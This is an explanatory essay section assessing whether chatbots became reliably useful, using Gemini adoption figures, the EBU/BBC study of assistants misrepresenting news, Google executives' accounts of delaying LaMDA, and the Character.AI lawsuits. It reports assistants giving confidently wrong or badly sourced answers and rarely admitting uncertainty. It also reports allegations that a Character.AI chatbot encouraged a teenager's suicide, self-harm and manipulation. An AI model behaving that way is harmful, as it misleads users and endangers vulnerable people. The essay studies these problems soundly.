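A monthly user may have opened the app only once. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) points out that Google has not explained how it defines a monthly user or published how many people pay. Google also builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and its office software, and has been replacing the older Google Assistant with it, so many of these users never chose to download it.

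Defaults can't explain all of the growth, though. The research firm Comscore counts the prompts that people in the United States type into seven assistants. Gemini's share rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a shift that large. Rijo also reports that Google's business customers and other outside developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute with its models, more than four times the rate of a year earlier. That increase is closer to the version of the forecast about business use.

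Hennessy was roughly right about use, and if anything too cautious. His example of a picture for a presentation has held up particularly well, since Google says Gemini now makes more than 150 million images a day.

### The forecast, measured by reliability

Reliability improved more slowly. The BBC tested how four assistants answered questions about the news and published the results in February 2025, two years after Hennessy spoke. It found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, later joined the BBC in a larger study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity.

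For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant in late May and early June 2025, in 14 languages. Audiences had asked these questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a viewpoint that the source didn't express).

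Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and 20% had significant problems of accuracy. Gemini did worst by a wide margin:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), led with the 45% figure, which readers could easily take to mean that nearly half the answers were false. The same reading of Gemini's 76% would be even further off, because that figure almost entirely measures bad citation. Only 4% of Gemini's answers had another significant problem without also having a sourcing problem.

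Bad citations can still be serious. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A year earlier, Google had promised to limit satire in AI Overviews. A listener who trusted Radio France would have had reason to believe the answer.

This figure doesn't measure the same thing as LaMDA's 2022 result, in which sources supported 73.2% of its factual replies. Raters credited LaMDA if they could confirm a claim in any authoritative source, while the EBU and BBC journalists applied a stricter test by checking whether the source the assistant had given supported the claim. The journalists also asked about current events, where facts change quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers to the Myanmar question had a significant problem,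 compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

Broadcasters have an interest in these results, since they compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act, but they also published evidence that the assistants had improved. Between the BBC's own two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, although about half of Gemini's still had one. But the assistants also became less likely to refuse a question, declining 0.5% in the larger study compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The drop reflects the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described, and it fits Hennessy's complaint that ChatGPT was always confident.

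Public trust in AI assistants has grown faster than their reliability. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

These measurements come from mid-2025. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, so the 76% shouldn't be taken as Gemini's current score. Rijo reports that free accounts lost the Flash and Pro models on 9 October and now have only Flash-Lite, and that consumers need a paid plan to use Argon. Google gave no reason for the change. It had also used a small model, a version of LaMDA, when it launched Bard in 2023.

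The forecast came true roughly on time if "truly useful" means that people find a chatbot worth using. If it means that they can trust its factual answers without checking them, the forecast had not come true for news by the latest date it allowed, February 2025, and the free assistants still fell short that summer.

### Hennessy's later view

Hennessy returned to the subject in his interview with The Stanford Review. The interview is undated, but two remarks place it between late 2025 and about the middle of 2026. Hennessy calls the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, "eight or nine years old", and the interviewer mentions Google's recent deal to supply AI chips to Anthropic, which the companies announced in October 2025.

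He called the rate of progress "simply stunning", even faster than that of the microprocessor or the internet. He still had doubts about unchecked output, and said that anyone who assumed AI-written code was "without flaws every time" would be careless. He saw a continuing role for human intelligence and diligence, and cited studies of medical diagnosis in which a doctor with an AI assistant did better than either alone.

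In 2023 Hennessy doubted that the public could use a system that was sometimes wrong. His later examples are programmers and doctors, who are trained to catch mistakes, and programmers can also run the code to see whether it works. Someone asking a chatbot about an earthquake doesn't have that training and can't test the answer that way.

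## How Google's leaders later explained the delay

Four senior people at Google later explained publicly why the company had not released its chatbot first. Jeff Dean spoke in February 2025, Sundar Pichai in October 2025 and April 2026, Sergey Brin in December 2025, and Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, in May 2026. None of them disputed Hennessy's view that the system had serious faults, but they disagreed about whether Google was right to wait. Only Brin said plainly that it had also invested too little.

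### What was wrong with the chatbot

Pichai gave his first account at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said the internal chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product." Hennessy had talked about whether the technology was ready, but Pichai also considered whether people would accept it from Google. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he said Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, much as managers had told staff in December 2022.

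Pichai gave a second, more technical account on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. PPC Land dates the appearance to 7 April 2026. Pichai said Google had limited LaMDA to the narrow demonstrations in AI Test Kitchen because it had no complete version trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out".

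The LaMDA paper supports Pichai's account of the training, since it describes no reinforcement learning. It is harder to judge how toxic the system was, because most of the fully fine-tuned model's replies had passed Google's safety test and Pichai didn't say which version he had used.

The lack of RLHF also explains only part of what Hennessy described, since OpenAI had used RLHF on ChatGPT, which still produced false statements. If Google held back because of that lack, toxic replies mattered more to the decision than wrong ones.

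Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, emphasized wrong answers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in February 2025. He said Google had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", and a search engine should ideally be right every time. The models "were not near that bar". He added that they also had safety problems and might say offensive things.

Reporting from early 2023 adds a commercial motive. That March, The Wall Street Journal published a history of Google's chatbots, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil in 2013, and he built several chatbots. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, later built a much more capable one. Executives said it fell short of the company's standards for "safety and fairness", according to Digital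 Trends. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, they also feared for Google's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion.

Pichai, Brin and Fox do not give that fear as a reason in their published remarks, but Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he became head of Microsoft's AI division, remembers it. Windows Central quotes him as saying that about half of his colleagues were "brutal skeptics" who expected endless hallucinations and safety problems, and who thought a chatbot would undermine search. He said the other half thought chatbots were the future of search.

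### Whether Google was right to wait

In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recording of his talk at Stanford's engineering school, Brin says Google "for sure messed up" and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He calls OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight".

Brin accepted that chatbots say dumb things but thought this should not stop a release. He said that when he uses them himself, he asks for five ideas, expects to recognise about three as junk, and works on the other two.

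Later in the talk, a student asked how to avoid repeating earlier mistakes, and Brin said he had made the opposite one with Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, by trying to sell it before it was cheap or polished enough. He advised developing an idea fully before publicity and rising costs impose a deadline. The two regrets are compatible, since a company can correct a chatbot on its own servers but can't easily fix hardware it has already sold. Brin was evidently not arguing that early release is always better, and he judged both cases after he knew how they had turned out.

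Fox defended the decision to wait. In *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, Smith (2026) describes asking him on stage whether Google should have thrown caution to the wind and released its products sooner. Fox said it would not have been "the right thing for us to #YOLO", internet slang for acting recklessly. The wording made the question easy to answer, since few executives would recommend recklessness to a room full of advertisers. Fox didn't have to say whether Google could have released a clearly labelled experiment earlier, which is roughly what it later did with Bard.

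He also said he was surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was, and surprised that people embraced it anyway. Yet he added that people don't want incorrect information and that a reputation for accuracy had served Google well. Both can be true if people tolerate errors for the other things a chatbot does. But his surprise suggests that Google had overestimated how much errors would put people off.

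Pichai credited OpenAI with going first and said Google had been heading toward its own launch. At Dreamforce he guessed that in a different world Google would have launched "maybe a few months down the line". On Cheeky Pint he guessed nine months. Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release. If he was counting from then, the nine-month guess implies that ChatGPT brought Bard forward by about five months, while "a few months" implies that it hardly changed the date.

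LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, told Kantrowitz in October 2023 that fear of bad publicity had held the chatbot back, according to *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Part of that fear came from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had started producing Nazi messages within a day. Nemade was convinced that Google would not have released the technology without pressure from OpenAI. Suleyman remembers the delay similarly. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said, according to ITPro, and he left soon afterwards to co-found a startup.

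Neither man is neutral. Suleyman now works for a competitor, and Nemade, as a product manager, would naturally think his product should have gone out. But Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 and was still offering the public only a few restricted demonstrations when ChatGPT appeared. That fits Nemade's account better than the idea that a launch was a few months away.

### Whether Google had invested too little

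Brin also complained that Google "underinvested" after its researchers published the transformer paper in 2017. He said the company didn't take the work seriously enough and didn't necessarily put money into the computing power that larger models needed.

Pichai rejected part of this criticism when Collison asked why other companies had turned the transformer into products. He said researchers had developed it to improve translation, and Google had immediately used it in search. Two language models built on it, BERT and MUM, produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. His account is compatible with Brin's, because a company can use an invention well in its existing product and still spend too little on a new one.

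Pichai also conceded that Google had fallen behind on the most advanced language models. He thought the company might have missed a signal that OpenAI could see through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Improvement between generations of models may have been more obvious in programming than in conversation.

Underinvestment could also explain why the chatbot wasn't ready. Google could afford the staff and computing power that RLHF requires, and OpenAI had described the method in a paper months before it released ChatGPT. If Google still had no complete chatbot trained this way in late 2022, that was at least partly because of how it had chosen to use its money and its researchers' time. So Hennessy and Pichai may have correctly said the system wasn't ready but not explained why.

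Dean also attributed the delay to Google misjudging what people would use a chatbot for. It hadn't appreciated how useful the models could be for things nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. Google had seen hints of this during the pandemic lockdowns, when many employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. But anyone who judges a chatbot as a search engine will count all its errors and overlook much of its value. Dean said that "maybe" Google would have liked to release a chatbot earlier, but he thought the path it took was "not a bad path".

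All these men were speaking with hindsight, and Dean, Pichai, Brin and Fox had a stake in how the delay was explained. Pichai was chief executive throughout the delay, and Dean was head of Google's AI division when ChatGPT appeared. Fox was speaking at Google's annual event for advertisers, who buy space next to its answers. Brin's admission is better evidence than a defence would be, because it reflects badly on a company he co-founded and still helps to govern. But it did him little harm by then, since his host had just described Google as a $4 trillion company. Google's recovery also makes the delay look less damaging than it did in February 2023.

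### Why a startup may release first

OpenAI and Google could have had equally faulty chatbots and still been right, from a business point of view, to make opposite decisions. A simple calculation shows how. Let G be what a company gains by releasing its chatbot and W what it loses by waiting, for example because customers go to a rival. Let N be the number of bad answers the chatbot will give, and d the damage each one does to the company. Release pays when

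G + W > N × d

The figures below are invented, and every row assumes 50 million bad answers.

| Company | Gain from release | Cost of waiting | Damage per bad answer | Total damage | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, no rival | $60 million | $0 | $2 | $100 million | No |
| Large company, rival has launched | $60 million | $50 million | $2 | $100 million | Yes |
| Startup | $60 million | $0 | $0.10 | $5 million | Yes |

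The large company first holds back its chatbot because a gain of $60 million doesn't justify $100 million of damage. Then a rival launches, and waiting would cost the company $50 million. The gain from release and the avoided loss now total $110 million, so the company releases the chatbot without making it more accurate. Without the rival, it would have had to cut the number of bad answers by more than 40%, to below 30 million, to justify release. The startup releases its chatbot immediately.

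A bad answer probably harmed Google more than it harmed OpenAI. The analyst Dexter Thillien said in Fortune in February 2023 that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". People who stop trusting Google's answers may search less and see fewer advertisements. Google probably also had less to gain, because a chatbot would answer some questions that had previously brought people to a page of advertisements, and each answer cost more to produce. Smith calls this an innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company hesitates over a new technology because it threatens the existing business.

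A rival can also reduce the damage from each bad answer. Smith took Fox to mean that Google's brand required a competitor to go first and get people used to a less reliable product. If that lowered the damage from $2 to $1.10 per answer, the total damage would be $55 million, and release would be profitable even if waiting cost nothing. Pichai seems to have meant something similar when he said ChatGPT's launch excited him because "the window had shifted". But it can't have shifted very far by February 2023, when one wrong answer about a telescope contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value.

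The calculation's most important omission is harm to users that the company doesn't pay for. Someone who follows bad medical advice may lose far more than $2, and the company may never hear about it. A startup that bears only ten cents of the cost can therefore profit from a product that does more harm than good. Users also get benefits they don't pay for, so a full account could favour release or count against it.

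The calculation also leaves out what a company learns from a release. Nemade said that OpenAI released its products and then worked "with the community" to improve them. Millions of real conversations expose faults that testers never think of, although users have to run into those faults first. What the company learns makes an early release worth more than its immediate gain.

Finally, a single figure for damage leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that one bad answer in a million leads to a lawsuit costing $2 million. Fifty million bad answers would then lead to 50 lawsuits, costing $100 million in total. The startup that expected to lose $5 million would lose $105 million, and release would no longer be profitable.

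### Character.AI

Fortune (2025) recounts that De Freitas and Shazeer, frustrated that Google would not release their chatbot, left and founded Character.AI. The service, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, attracted a large following. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said it had been active for four years, which means it opened in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT.

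In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot modelled on a Game of Thrones character had encouraged him to take his own life, and he had also had sexualised conversations with it. Garcia argued for strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm done by its product even if nobody proves it was careless. Other families also sued, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

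Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. De Freitas, Shazeer and Google were also defendants and joined the settlement, so Google's refusal to release the original chatbot had not prevented it from being sued. Because Garcia settled, the court never ruled on whether the chatbot was responsible for her son's death.

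The central allegations concern harmful conversation rather than factual error. In a complaint filed the same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that Character.AI encouraged suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and exposed minors to sexual content, violence and drug use. A chatbot could do all of this without getting any facts wrong. The case therefore supports Hennessy's concern about "toxic things" and Pichai's later statement that LaMDA was too toxic to release, but it is weak evidence on whether Google was right to worry about hallucinations.

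Character.AI is also an imperfect guide to how LaMDA would have behaved in public, because it offered open-ended conversation with invented personalities and Google could have released something much more limited. But general-purpose assistants have faced similar claims. Fortune (2026) describes lawsuits against OpenAI, including one involving 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death.

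Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its court filing cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny. The lawsuits were therefore only one cause, and the company might have failed without them. They also came late, with Garcia suing about two years after the service opened, when it already had many users. The founders could therefore learn little from its early success about the release's eventual consequences.
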